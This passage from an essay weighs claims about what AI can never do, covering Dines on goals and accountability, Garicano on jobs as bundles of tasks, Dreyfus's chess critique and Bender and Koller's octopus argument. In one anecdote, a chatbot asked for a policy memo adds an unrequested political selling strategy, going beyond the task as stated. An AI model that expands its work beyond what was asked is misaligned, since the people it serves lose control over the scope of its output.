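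It is also unclear whether the remaining positions need a machine to have goals of its own. An employer wants somebody to ring unhappy customers before they leave. If a system with a standing instruction to look after customers noticed the signs and rang, the employer would have no reason to ask whose goal it was. Dines can reply that the system would notice only the kinds of sign that people had listed. That is a prediction about performance, and at least one person who used to find it comforting has given it up. *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, published in Social Europe, describes its academic author's former belief that AI would execute while humans imagined. Then a chatbot kept proposing better ways to frame the author's questions, and when asked for a policy memo on a shortage of care workers, it added an unrequested strategy for selling the plan politically. This is one person's impression,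 and the chatbot only responded to questions, but it went beyond the task as stated.

Dines argues more convincingly from accountability, saying that a company needs a named person to answer to the regulator for a decision. Luis Garicano makes a similar point in DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*, arguing that most jobs are bundles of tasks that depend on each other. A family doctor has to understand a diagnosis in order to explain it to the patient and carry out the treatment, so the clinic can't simply hand the diagnosis to a machine. By his figures, the number of American programmers, who mostly write code, fell by 30% between May 2022 and May 2025, while the number of software developers, who also work out what users need, rose by 10%. These arguments would hold even if machines could set their own goals, since a patient would still want a doctor to answer for the treatment.

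AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives similar career advice without claiming that AI can never do something. It recommends building agency, taste and judgement because they complement what AI does, with the caveat that something like self-improving AI could break the pattern its whole framework depends on. Dines says he would change his mind if he saw a system that kept a stable identity for months, started useful work nobody had assigned, acted before it could fully justify doing so, and changed its behaviour if being wrong damaged its reputation. He also acknowledges his bias, since companies like his benefit if he is right.

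### Dreyfus, chess and the octopus

People who distrust claims like these often cite past cases, usually that of Hubert Dreyfus. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, observed that a ten-year-old novice had since beaten the program that Simon helped to write, and that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recounts with some glee that he then arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which beat him soundly. When a newsletter printed the game alongside his remark about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

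Dreyfus's remark was in the present tense, but he also argued that the limits of chess programs would turn out to be "a matter of principle". To judge whether a piece is in danger, a player has to consider the rest of the position, and describing the rest of the position involves judging which pieces are in danger. He thought that a program must either leave some of this out and play crudely, or go round in a circle and not play at all. People avoid this problem because they settle what "danger" means only as far as the next move requires. Programs avoided it by examining enormous numbers of positions with fairly crude measures, an approach he had underestimated. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, which showed that Dreyfus was wrong to call the limits a matter of principle.

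His wider critique was more accurate. He thought no program could handle everyday activities without definite rules, such as using language, because people learn them from examples and rely on context that nobody can spell out. Programs built from explicit rules did struggle with language for decades, and the systems that now manage it learned from examples, as he said people do. However, they run on digital computers, and he had said that progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

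Dreyfus's passage about goals has held up better than the one about chess. He argued that needs and goals can't be given as fixed data at the start of a problem, because we often find out what we needed only when something relieves our unease. Someone who feels restless may try a book and a walk, then phone a friend and realize they were lonely. An instruction to improve a program's overall quality is vague in much the same way. Dreyfus thought that only people could work with goals this vague. Coding agents now cope with many vague instructions, but his description of the difficulty still seems right.

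In a more recent example, the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bender and Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced nonsense.

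Today's chatbots answer that plea sensibly. Defenders of the argument can say that the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot is trained on a great deal of text about bears, and that companies no longer train models on text alone. They can also say that a useful answer isn't the same as understanding, which was the paper's main subject. That may defend the claim about meaning, but it doesn't defend the part with consequences for users, which was the expectation that a system of this kind would fail when somebody needed practical help.

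### How much the record counts

The record makes claims about what AI can never do look worse than they are, because events can refute such a claim but can't confirm it. Suppose that people made 100 of these claims in 1965, that 90 are true, and that engineers have since refuted the other 10. All the claims settled so far would be false, although most of the 100 are true. Optimists usually name a date, so their failures are easier to count, as when Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967.

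The record does say something about one way of arguing, which is to infer from a machine's present failure that no machine will succeed. Turing had already suspected that people generalise too readily from the machines they have met. Present failure is weak evidence because we would expect to see it either way. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that a task is impossible for machines and that it is possible but hard. If it is impossible, machines will certainly be failing at it today. If it is merely hard, there might be a 90% chance that they are still failing. Seeing them fail should then raise the person's estimate that it is impossible from 50% to

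$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 53\%$$

Failed attempts are stronger evidence that a task is impossible if people have tried hard for a long time with methods that ought to have worked, because they would probably have succeeded if the task were possible. But this evidence is weaker when the methods are changing quickly. Dines told Brady that AI is better at a known mathematical problem than at a novel idea, and the faster method for 3SUM that Claude had found appeared a month later.

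Papert's main complaint was that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution, without asking whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do better. Papert made a similar mistake himself when he and Minsky guessed wrongly about layered networks.

Papert did accept some limits. He wrote that no computer can draw a round square, and that nobody can program one to decide, for every statement in the predicate calculus (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is logically valid. He added that people can't do this either. That second limit still stands, as does the proof that a single threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or. Failed predictions about other limits, such as those about chess, don't make a valid proof about a defined class of systems less certain. They can only make us more careful to check that a new proof is valid and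 that the machines people apply it to belong to the class it covers.
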